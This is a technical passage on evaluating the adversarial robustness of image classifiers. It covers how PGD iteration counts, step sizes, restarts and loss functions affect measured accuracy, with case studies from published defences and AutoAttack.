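The rest is a matter of measurement. The 2019 checklist recommends plotting attack success against the number of iterations for at least a few inputs, and adding iterations until the curve levels off. In practice, an evaluator can do this as follows:

1. Run the attack on a sample of test images for far more iterations than seem necessary, and record the first iteration at which the model misclassifies each image.
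2. Plot the share of images that the model has classified correctly throughout the first 10, 20, 50 and 100 iterations, and so on.
3. Choose a count on the flat part of the curve and run the full test with it.
4. Double the count. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged, and the evaluator should double it again.

A single long run is enough to draw the whole curve, as long as the step size doesn't depend on the planned number of iterations. Recording the first mistake also matches how an attacker would act, since they would stop as soon as the model gets the image wrong.

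The checklist does not specify how small a change counts as no change. A sensible standard is to compare the change with the size of the claimed improvement. If a paper reports that a defence adds one point of robust accuracy, a fall of half a point after doubling the number of iterations is too much. The same fall hardly matters if the claim is that accuracy rises from 0% to 40%.

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) attacked several adversarially trained ImageNet networks at a budget of 16/255. One network's accuracy levelled off, falling only from 39.5% after 500 iterations to 39.0% after 2,000. Two others, which had trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images, had fallen to 20.9% and 23.0% at 2,000 iterations and were still losing accuracy. A longer attack would probably have lowered both scores.

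As a rough guide, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with a step size of 1, generally converge in under 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and under 1,000 on ImageNet. Both figures are well above the 16 iterations that an attack with these settings needs to cross the region. However, they cite work by Qian and Wegman in which white-box gradient descent needed a million iterations. They also accept that an attack with very few iterations can be correct, but warn that this takes much more thought and care.

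The number of iterations also matters more for some attacks and models than for others. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) varied this number in two attacks on classifiers for tabular data. Extra iterations of a gradient-based attack made little difference for conventional models but seemed to matter more for foundation models. Extra iterations of a search-based attack mattered mainly on a dataset of web addresses and for two kinds of model built from decision trees.

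A reported iteration count is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers one run or several. *SDM* (2026) introduces an attack and compares it with others on a defended CIFAR-10 network, using between 10 and 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, levelled off only after 500. But its counts are totals across restarts, with five restarts for totals up to 100 and ten for larger ones. A total of 500 therefore means ten runs of 50 iterations, and totals of 100 and 200 both mean runs of 20. The paper concludes that Auto-PGD is inadequate when compute is very limited, but at a total of 20 each of the five runs had only four iterations, and a single run of 20 might have done better.

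A flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped making progress. If a defence masks its gradients, accuracy may level off early and stay high, and extra iterations will not reveal the problem.

### Feature denoising: from 10 to 2,000 iterations

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested ImageNet networks with up to 2,000 iterations of PGD, which they believed nobody had done before. The tests used all 50,000 validation images and an L∞ budget of 16 levels. Their defence combines adversarial training with extra blocks that reduce noise in the network's features, the intermediate values it computes from an image.

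The table shows accuracy under attack for four of their networks. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Network | 10 iterations | 100 iterations | 2,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, no denoising | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| Same, but without the 1×1 convolutions | 52.1% | 36.8% | – |
| Competition entry | 56.0% | 40.4% | – |

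Stopping the attack at 10 iterations instead of 2,000 would have made the denoising network's accuracy look 13.1 points higher. Most of the fall came in the first 100 iterations. Accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 iterations, which suggests that the attack had nearly converged.

The step size was 1 level for the longer attacks but 1.6 levels for the 10-iteration attack. Ten steps of 1 level would not have reached the edge of the region, which is 16 levels from the original image. Ten steps of 1.6 levels can just reach it but can't cross from one edge to the other, so some of the fall between 10 and 100 iterations may be due to the limited distance the 10-iteration attack can travel.

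All of these attacks were also targeted, with a random target class for each image, so untargeted attacks might have lowered the accuracies further.

Running the attacks for more iterations changed some comparisons between networks much more than others. Denoising improved accuracy by 3.2 points at 10 iterations and 3.4 points at 2,000. Xie and colleagues also removed the 1×1 convolution from each denoising block, a layer that processes the smoothed features before the network adds them back to the originals. The accuracy of the networks with and without this layer differed by 3.6 points at 10 iterations and 8.7 points at 100.

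The longer test changes the conclusion as well as the size of the gap. At 10 iterations, the network without the 1×1 convolutions looked about as robust as the one with no denoising. After 100 iterations, its accuracy was 36.8%, lower than that of the network with no denoising after 2,000. Smoothing features without the 1×1 convolutions therefore seems to make the network less robust.

The competition entry was a different architecture with denoising blocks throughout. It was slightly ahead of the denoising ResNet-152 at 10 iterations and 5.1 points behind at 100. Xie and colleagues note that they trained it with slightly different settings, so the result is little evidence of which architecture is better. But it shows that a 10-iteration test can rank two defended networks in the wrong order.

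### Adversarial logit pairing: from 27.9% to 0.6%

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reported a far larger improvement on ImageNet than earlier defences had achieved. Logits are the scores that a network gives each class before converting them into probabilities. In adversarial logit pairing, the developer trains on both clean and attacked images, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

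λ · D(z(x), z(x′))

Here z(x) and z(x′) are the logits for a clean image and its attacked version, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make the network produce similar logits for both images.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the pairing penalty and 1.5% for the best earlier defence in their comparison. Each figure was the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they tried. But with a budget of up to 16/255, none of the attacks used more than 10 iterations or a step larger than 2/255. They could therefore move a pixel value by at most 20/255, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed region but not to cross from one side to the other. On MNIST, a much simpler dataset of handwritten digits, the same researchers had used 40 iterations.

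Using few iterations in training was reasonable because each one adds another full gradient computation for every image, and training took about six days on a cluster of 53 GPUs. The added computation is a much weaker reason to use few iterations in the final test, which isn't repeated for every pass through the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues re-evaluated the defence on a model its developers had released. They first used the developers' evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD iterations from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 iterations. With randomly chosen targets, this attack reduced accuracy to 0.6%.

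Plots of the loss around individual images help explain why the defence had looked effective. Each image was moved along the sign of the gradient and along a random direction. Logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier than an undefended network's, and lower close to the original image. PGD follows the local slope, so it needed more iterations to find a change that fooled the model. It still found one in nearly every case, and with perturbations of up to 16/255 both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

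Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. They were still investigating those models when Engstrom and colleagues published. The 27.9% came from an Inception-v3 network and the 0.6% from a ResNet. The two figures therefore describe different networks, not one network under a weak and a strong attack, and by themselves they don't rule out that the unreleased models were more robust.

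Later evidence makes this unlikely. Xie and Yuille trained a ResNet-101 with the original paper's settings, changed slightly to suit their hardware. Its accuracy was 38.1% under PGD-10 and 2.1% under PGD-2000. Mosbach and colleagues also reported in 2018 that logit pairing can fool gradient-based attacks.

Xie and Yuille then changed the training settings one at a time. The number of attack iterations used in training mattered most:

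| Iterations in training | Accuracy under PGD-10 | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 48.8% | 23.0% |

A 10-iteration test would have shown almost none of an improvement of nearly 20 points. It would also have led to the wrong choice of model, because the version with the highest accuracy under PGD-10, at 50.2%, had only 0.8% under PGD-2000.

(The PGD-10 figures may be too high for another reason. The paper gives a step size of 1 level and mentions no exception for short attacks. If the 10-iteration tests used it, they could move each value by only 10 of the permitted 16 levels.)

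Some versions of logit pairing are therefore somewhat robust, but the original test could not have distinguished them from versions with almost no robustness.

### How often a short attack misleads

The two ImageNet cases involve a handful of networks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect across 42 pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into features for other systems to use. They added a simple classifier to each and attacked it with an L2 budget of 0.25, on up to 994 images. Each test used step sizes of ε/4 and ε/10, with five restarts for each.

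Survival is the share of initially correct images for which the true class still scores higher than the class that was its closest rival before the attack. For the encoder ViT-B/16, survival fell from 60.1% at 10 attack iterations to 8.4% at 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The limited distance an attack can move in 10 iterations doesn't fully explain these losses, because ten steps of ε/4 can already cross the region of allowed perturbations.

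Survival at 10 iterations did not predict which encoders would collapse under longer attacks. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006. Even 200 iterations were not always enough. In five encoders, the researchers ran 500 iterations on images that had survived 200, and this broke 27.9% of the images in the most fragile group.

Something else in the short test did predict the collapse. For each image, Huang and colleagues calculated a quantity they call drift:

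drift = (D_PGD − D_FGSM) / L

The margin is the true class's score minus its rival's. D_PGD and D_FGSM are the amounts by which PGD and a single-step attack reduce the margin, and L is the reduction the single step would achieve if the network were linear. A high drift means that PGD has already reduced the margin much more than one step could, which suggests that more iterations will reduce it further. The median drift at 10 iterations had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss.

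Drift could help someone who has many models and can only run the longer test on a few of them. Choosing the 11 encoders with the highest drift would have found 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing 11 by survival would have found 5, about as many as choosing at random. The robustness figure still has to come from the longer test.

Most of these encoders had no defence. The four adversarially robust ones lost no survival between 10 and 200 iterations, but the budget was small and their margins were much larger to begin with. Xie and colleagues' results show that adversarially trained networks can lose a lot of accuracy over the same range when the budget is larger.

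### The attacker's compute and the evaluator's

Carlini and colleagues argue that there are few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 iterations of gradient descent but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues go further and consider it meaningless to limit an attacker artificially to fewer than several thousand iterations.

In the tests by Huang and colleagues, going from 10 to 200 iterations raised the total attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. If the larger total covered all 994 images for all 42 encoders, each image took about 3.5 seconds of GPU time per encoder, for 2,000 gradient steps across all the restarts and step sizes. An attacker who wants to get one image past a classifier could easily spend that long, which supports testing with more iterations.

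Eykholt and colleagues quote Athalye and colleagues' remark in arguing that researchers assume overly powerful attackers. Their query monitor could slow down an attacker who must use the deployed system, but not one with a private copy of the model. An evaluation should therefore test such protections directly rather than imitate them with a low iteration count in a white-box test.

Computation limits how many iterations an evaluator can run, though. The evaluator must attack thousands of images to estimate accuracy, while an attacker may need only one. The computation required grows almost in proportion to the number of iterations, as *SDM* also notes. A 2,000-iteration test on the full ImageNet validation set takes up to 100 million gradient computations for each network.

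An evaluator can save compute without weakening the attack by running a short attack on every image and a long one only on the images the model still classifies correctly. Once the model has misclassified an altered image, there is no need to attack that image again. If 40% of the images remain after the short attack, doubling the length of the long attack takes 40% of the compute it would take on the full set.

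Testing fewer images is safer than running fewer iterations. A random sample may give an accuracy that is too high or too low, but the evaluator can calculate the likely size of the error. Running too few iterations can only make the accuracy too high, and the evaluator can't tell by how much without running the longer attack.

### How two 2026 papers justify shorter attacks

Researchers still use short attacks, and some explain why. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) followed PGD step by step on small networks trained to classify clothing images from Fashion-MNIST. The attack used 20 iterations with a step size of ε/4, which easily passes the distance test because eight such steps can cross the region. Durgule justifies stopping at 20 on the grounds that the average loss had levelled off before then.

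That evidence is relevant but weaker than a flat accuracy curve, because the average loss can look flat while a few images near the decision boundary are still changing class. A run with 40 iterations would have settled the question with little compute on networks this small, but the paper doesn't report one. Durgule also used PGD-20 to train the two defended networks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defence with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate robustness.

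Durgule argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the comparison behind this argument doesn't support it, because the losses and accuracies come from attacks at different budgets. After 20 iterations at a budget of 0.1, the two defended networks had similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440. Their robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% were measured at a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar robustness.

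The paper's other, more useful suggestion is to record the iteration at which the model first misclassifies each image and plot the distribution. An evaluator can use this plot to check whether the attack has converged. If the model is still misclassifying new images in the last few iterations, the attack was too short. Durgule presents the work as a diagnostic study of one dataset and one small architecture, and does not claim that 20 iterations are enough elsewhere.

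Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, made a more consequential cut. The paper proposes a new final layer for adversarially trained networks, which classifies an image by how close its features are to a typical example of each class. Wang tested it with a reduced AutoAttack that used 40 steps instead of the default 100, left out one of the four attacks and covered only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, because computing resources were limited to a single GPU.

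Wang gives three arguments for the lower count:

- vulnerable images usually fail within fewer steps, and extra steps do not significantly raise the success rate on robust ones;
- an earlier paper by Bartoldson and colleagues used the same reduction;
- the comparison is fair because every network faced the same attack.

The first argument is plausible for networks that other researchers have already tested thoroughly. Wang acknowledges that the attack misses some borderline images, and estimates that the reported accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. This openness is helpful, but the estimate covers only the original networks, because the new versions have no leaderboard scores. Some of the gap may also be sampling error, since testing 2,500 images gives a standard error of about 0.9 points at these accuracies.

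The precedent from Bartoldson and colleagues is weak evidence, because convergence depends on the model. The fairness argument is the weakest of the three, because the same number of iterations can produce different errors for different networks. In the ablation by Xie and colleagues, one version lost 10.2 points when the iterations went from 10 to 100, and the other lost 15.3. Wang's new layer is also likely to be harder to attack than the original, because its output can jump when the image changes slightly. To address this problem, the paper also reports attacks on two smoother substitute models, but it does not show that 40 steps were enough for them.

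The missing check matters most for the smallest improvements. On CIFAR-10, the new layer raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 to 5.6 points, so an error of half a point would not change the overall result. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of the three gains were only 0.4 and 0.8 points. Running 100 steps on the images that survived 40 steps, for both the original and the modified networks, would show whether those gains are real.

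## Step size, restarts and loss function

An attack can stop making progress long before it has found every image that fools the model. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to withstand attacks at an L∞ budget of 8/255. PGD left its accuracy at 53.13% after 20 iterations and 53.08% after 500. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to 47.30%, so PGD had levelled off almost six points too high, even though 20 iterations would pass the doubling test.

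An attack can get stuck like this because of its step size, its starting point or the loss function it is designed to increase. Extra iterations rarely help with any of these.

### Step size

PGD with small steps can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but lower than somewhere else in the permitted region. Larger steps can carry the attack past such a point.

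Steps can also be too large. Under an L∞ budget with a step size of 2ε, any pixel value with a non-zero gradient lands on one edge of its permitted range, wherever it was before. The attack then tries only combinations of extreme values, so it can't make small adjustments.

The best step size differs between models, so an evaluator should try several on a sample of images. Croce and Hein compared step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models, with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. Momentum with a step size of ε/4 gave the lowest accuracy most often, but 2ε worked best against some defences that masked their gradients.

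The evaluator doesn't have to pick a single winner. With per-image scoring, successes from the whole search can go towards the final figure.

### Logit squeezing: from 70.6% to 5.0%

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) measured the effects of step size and restarts. They studied adversarial logit pairing and two other methods that Kannan and colleagues had proposed alongside it. Logit squeezing penalises large logits during training, and clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two unaltered images. Neither method requires attacking the training images, so both are much faster than adversarial training.

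They ran three attacks on 1,000 random test images from each dataset:

- The short attack used common default settings: 40 iterations of 2.55 levels on MNIST, where the budget was 76.5 levels, and 10 iterations of 2 levels on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, where it was 16.
- The long attack used 200 iterations of 50 levels on MNIST, and 400 iterations of 4 levels on the other two.
- The repeated attack ran the long one from many random starting points, 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the others.

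Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The attacks on it were targeted, and the others were untargeted.

| Network | Short attack | Long attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
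| Tiny ImageNet, logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, released logit pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

The short MNIST attack could change a pixel value by at most 102 levels, enough to reach the edge of the permitted region from the original image but not to cross from one edge to the other. The long attack changed both the step size and the number of iterations, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of each. Mosbach and colleagues also tried a grid of settings on MNIST and found that larger steps combined with more iterations worked better than the defaults.

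The last column shows the effect of restarts alone. They lowered the logit squeezing network's accuracy on MNIST by another 34 points, but the adversarially trained network's by less than five. Plots of the loss around individual images suggest that this is because logit squeezing and logit pairing can produce a surface with many local maxima, and a single run usually ends at one that doesn't fool the model.

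An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs did not solve the problem by itself. With a single start, it left the MNIST logit squeezing network at 54.1%.

The weak attack would also have led to the wrong choice of defence. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked more robust under the short attack than every version of adversarial training or adversarial logit pairing in the comparison, but it was less robust than all of them under the repeated attack. Similarly, on Tiny ImageNet, a logit pairing model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from the highest accuracy in the comparison to well below the adversarially trained networks.

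On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial logit pairing to a network trained on half clean and half attacked images raised accuracy under the repeated attack from 7.3% to 10.5%, but adding it to one trained only on attacked images made almost no difference (6.7% and 6.4%). Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains were real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

### How many restarts

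Suppose a random starting point leads to a successful attack on a certain image with probability p. If the starting points are independent, the chance that n restarts find at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a single restart has a one in a thousand chance of finding an adversarial example for an image, 10 restarts succeed about 1% of the time, 100 restarts about 10%, and 10,000 almost always. An evaluator who stopped at 10 would nearly always record the image as correctly classified.

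Mosbach and colleagues attacked individual MNIST images 10,000 times each and plotted the final losses for a network trained with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a good starting point led to a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake. They put that threshold at −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Above it, the true class has a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine classes must have a higher probability.

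Evaluating a defence rarely requires thousands of restarts. As with iterations, the evaluator can plot accuracy against the number of restarts and add more until the curve is flat.

Better starting points can save some of this work. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built on an earlier method that gives each class a random weight, changes the image over a few steps to increase the weighted sum of the class scores, and starts PGD from the result. They noticed that the weights behind successful attacks followed a different pattern for each defence, so their version learns the pattern from the first run and uses it to choose later starting points.

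They also tried reversing the learned pattern, to see how much a bad start could cost. Each attack had five restarts of 30 iterations:

| Defence | Random weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 59.9% | 59.7% | 60.0% |
| Interpolation | 42.5% | 40.0% | 55.5% |

The starting point made almost no difference to the apparent accuracy of the first defence, but bad starting points raised that of the second by more than 15 percentage points.

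### An ensemble defence: from 48% to 0%

Tramèr and colleagues changed an attack one setting at a time and recorded the effect. The defence they attacked was an ensemble of networks trained to differ in the probabilities they gave to the wrong classes, which was meant to make it harder to fool the whole ensemble with one small change. The defence's developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.01.

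Two odd results in the published evaluation suggested that the attacks had not converged. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy to the network's 27.8%. An attack called BIM also tended to do better than PGD, although the two differ only in that BIM starts from the original image. The evaluation had used only 10 iterations with a step size of ε/10, so an attack starting from the original image could reach the edge of the permitted region only if it never changed direction.

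Tramèr and colleagues started from the developers' own evaluation code and made these changes in turn:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Triple the step size | 26% |
| Raise the number of iterations to 50 | 20% |
| Raise it to 250 | 10% |
| Attack each image three times | 7% |
| Add the B&B attack | 5% |
| Repeat the B&B attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Tripling the step size nearly halved the accuracy without extra iterations. But the size of each drop doesn't show how important that setting is in general, because it depends on the changes made before it. For example, extra iterations might have lowered the accuracy much more at the original step size.

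Running the attack for more than 250 iterations made no difference. The attack had converged according to the doubling test, so an evaluator could have reported 10% robust accuracy for a defence whose actual robust accuracy was zero.

The B&B (Brendel and Bethge) attack succeeded on the images that PGD could not break. While PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards, B&B starts from an altered image, far outside the budget, that the model already gets wrong, and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images using PGD with a budget of 0.15, then ran B&B for 20 steps.

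The ensemble's original evaluation used many attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and a version with momentum) are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too. A single attack that works differently would have been more informative.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that evaluators would not have to choose a step size. It starts with large steps to explore the permitted region, then makes them smaller if progress stalls:

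1. Choose the total number of iterations, N, and set the step size to 2ε.
2. At each iteration, take an ordinary PGD step from the current image xₜ to a candidate z, then add momentum:

   xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (z − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

3. At set checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size. Halve it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss so far has not improved since.
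4. After halving, return to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

(The return in step 4 is not a restart, because the attack doesn't draw a new random starting point.)

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the N iterations. The next comes 19% of N later, and each gap after that is three percentage points shorter, down to a minimum of 6%. When N is 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

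The schedule therefore depends on N. A run of 1,000 iterations keeps its largest step size for at least the first 220, whereas a run of 100 may halve it after 22. Croce and Hein found that with a larger N the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. To check whether Auto-PGD has converged, an evaluator has to run it separately for each value of N, whereas one long run is enough for fixed-step PGD.

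Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with momentum PGD at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The fixed-step attacks tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD, whatever their step size. In a broader test, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy more than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were defences that masked their gradients, where a constant step size of 2ε worked best, so a few fixed step sizes are still worth trying on such defences.

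### When the loss function is the problem

Most PGD attacks try to increase the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The model computes its probabilities from the logits z:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is:

∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i)

If the model is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so both terms nearly vanish. A tiny gradient isn't a problem for PGD under an L∞ budget, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry. But if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, the gradient has no sign, so the attack has no direction to follow.

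Suppose the true class's logit is 110 higher than the second-highest logit. The ratio of the second class's probability to the true class's is then e⁻¹¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁸, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. Dividing every logit by 10 reduces the gap to 11 and raises the ratio to about 0.00002, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The model still chooses the same class for every image.

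Croce and Hein tested this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the estimate of robustness much more accurate. On the same defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.7%, barely below the 81.3% on unaltered images. Using a different loss and attacking each wrong class in turn reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

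Cross-entropy also has a problem that has nothing to do with rounding, which is that a higher loss doesn't always mean a more successful attack. Take a model with ten classes and two altered versions of an image:

- in the first, the true class has a probability of 40% and the other nine share the rest equally, so the loss is 0.92 and the model is still right;
- in the second, the true class has 45% and one rival has 55%, so the loss is only 0.80 but the model is wrong.

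Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always correspond to stronger attacks, and they recommend using one, though not as an absolute rule. To attack a defence that took a majority vote among three networks, they averaged the networks' probabilities, knowing that this loss was inconsistent. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, avoids the problem in the example by comparing the true class with its strongest rival:

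margin loss = max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) − z_y

It is positive when the model is wrong and negative when it is right. But its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle mask the gradient here too. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes this dependence:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max(zᵢ for i ≠ y) ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has a logit of 8 and the next two classes have 5 and 2, the DLR is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 10 to each, gives the same answer. For a targeted attack on class t, the loss becomes:

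targeted DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

The choice of loss had a larger effect than the choice between PGD and Auto-PGD in Croce and Hein's tests. They give average accuracies over their L∞ models for Auto-PGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best:

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
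| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Margin loss and DLR perform similarly on average, but DLR is the safer choice. On individual models, accuracy under attack was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and at most 5 points lower. Under L2 budgets, the choice of loss made little difference.

Sriramanan and colleagues tried another approach, an attack they call GAMA. Its loss is the margin between class probabilities plus an extra term:

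L = max(fⱼ(x′) for j ≠ y) − f_y(x′) + λ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

In this formula f gives the model's class probabilities, and the extra term grows as they change. This smooths the loss surface early on and pushes the image towards classes that are already gaining probability. The attack gradually reduces λ to zero, so by the end it maximises only the margin.

On the network from the start of this section, 100 iterations of GAMA reduced accuracy to 47.76%, while 500 iterations of PGD reduced it to 53.08%. The loss may not account for all of the difference, because GAMA also starts from a different kind of random noise and reduces its step size as it runs.

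### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of Auto-PGD, and the other two work differently:

| Attack | What it does | Default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss for the true class | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Aims at one wrong class at a time | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that produces the target class | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
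| Square Attack | Searches at random, using only the model's scores | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they cover only the nine of 999 wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

Square Attack needs no gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the other three attacks fail. FAB uses gradients, but it works directly with the logits and avoids the cross-entropy problem.

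None of the four attacks would be reliable alone. For each attack, Croce and Hein found the model on which it fell furthest behind the best of the four. The gap was less than 12 points for targeted DLR, but 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. In the most extreme case, targeted DLR reduced a defence's accuracy to zero, while cross-entropy left it at 89.5%.

A published AutoAttack figure may come from an older version. According to the project's documentation, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, its developers switched from the untargeted to the targeted forms of DLR and FAB in August 2020.

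The fixed settings also limit AutoAttack. It never repeats an attack on the same target from a new random start, so it can miss images that the attack would break only from a rare starting point. One run is sometimes too few. When the RobustBench team reran Square Attack with 30 restarts, one model's accuracy fell much further.

### A network on which the attacks agree

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, proposed a form of adversarial training for larger budgets, and tested it with a wide range of attacks to check for gradient masking. These are some of the results for a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255:

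| Attack | Iterations per run | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |
| PGD | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37% |
| GAMA | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
| GAMA, several target classes | 100 | 5 | 50.90% |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 50.88% |

(The 20 runs of AutoAttack appear to be one of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, nine each of targeted DLR and targeted FAB, and one of Square Attack.)

More iterations and restarts did little to make up for a less effective attack. The attack in the second row used up to 50,000 gradient computations per image and still left accuracy four points higher than a single 100-iteration run of GAMA.

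By contrast, four stronger attacks that Addepalli and colleagues tried, with different losses and starting points, all left accuracy between 50.94% and 51.47%. Such agreement is better evidence of robustness than a flat curve from one attack, because a fault that stops one method is less likely to stop them all.

They also tested a larger network trained in the same way. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 58.04%, and adding a separate multi-targeted attack lowered this by only 0.01 points. Liu and colleagues later tested a network with the same training method, architecture and reported AutoAttack accuracy, and reduced its accuracy to 57.98%. These figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, but the improvements have become very small.

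### Spending iterations on images that may still break

AutoAttack is expensive because it runs every remaining attack on every image that has survived so far, including those that will never break. Liu and colleagues' Adaptive Auto Attack saves iterations by giving up on the least promising images. It combines the learned starting points described earlier with a rule for dropping images:

1. Attack every image for 25 iterations.
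2. Before each restart, rank the surviving images by their margin loss.
3. Drop those with the lowest loss, where the model is furthest from making a mistake. The share rises by ten percentage points per restart up to 90%, then more slowly to 97%.
4. Attack the rest for five more iterations than last time, up to 50.

To justify the rule, Liu and colleagues attacked five defended models for 2,000 iterations and checked how the images on which the attack eventually succeeded had ranked by loss. After 100 iterations, these images were typically in the top 60%. Later they were in the top 5%, or even the top 0.1%. The attack was therefore unlikely to succeed on an image ranked near the bottom.

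Across nearly 50 models, Adaptive Auto Attack always left lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, by 0.1 points on average. It also needed over 80% fewer gradient computations on most defences, but the saving was much smaller on some, such as Feature Scatter, where it was about a third.

The rule is a sensible way to use limited compute, but it counts each dropped image as correctly classified without testing it further. A low loss may mean that the image is hard to attack or that masked gradients have stalled the attack. If compute allows, the evaluator should run a different kind of attack on the dropped images before publishing a final figure.

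### Comparing attacks at equal cost

Liu and colleagues describe their attack, Adaptive Auto Attack, as ten times faster than AutoAttack, but the factor depends on whether one counts forward or backward passes. A forward pass runs the model on an image to get its output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Adaptive Auto Attack used 10.4 times fewer forward passes on average, but only 5.4 times fewer backward passes. Much of the difference comes from Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack that uses up to 5,000 forward passes per image and no backward passes.

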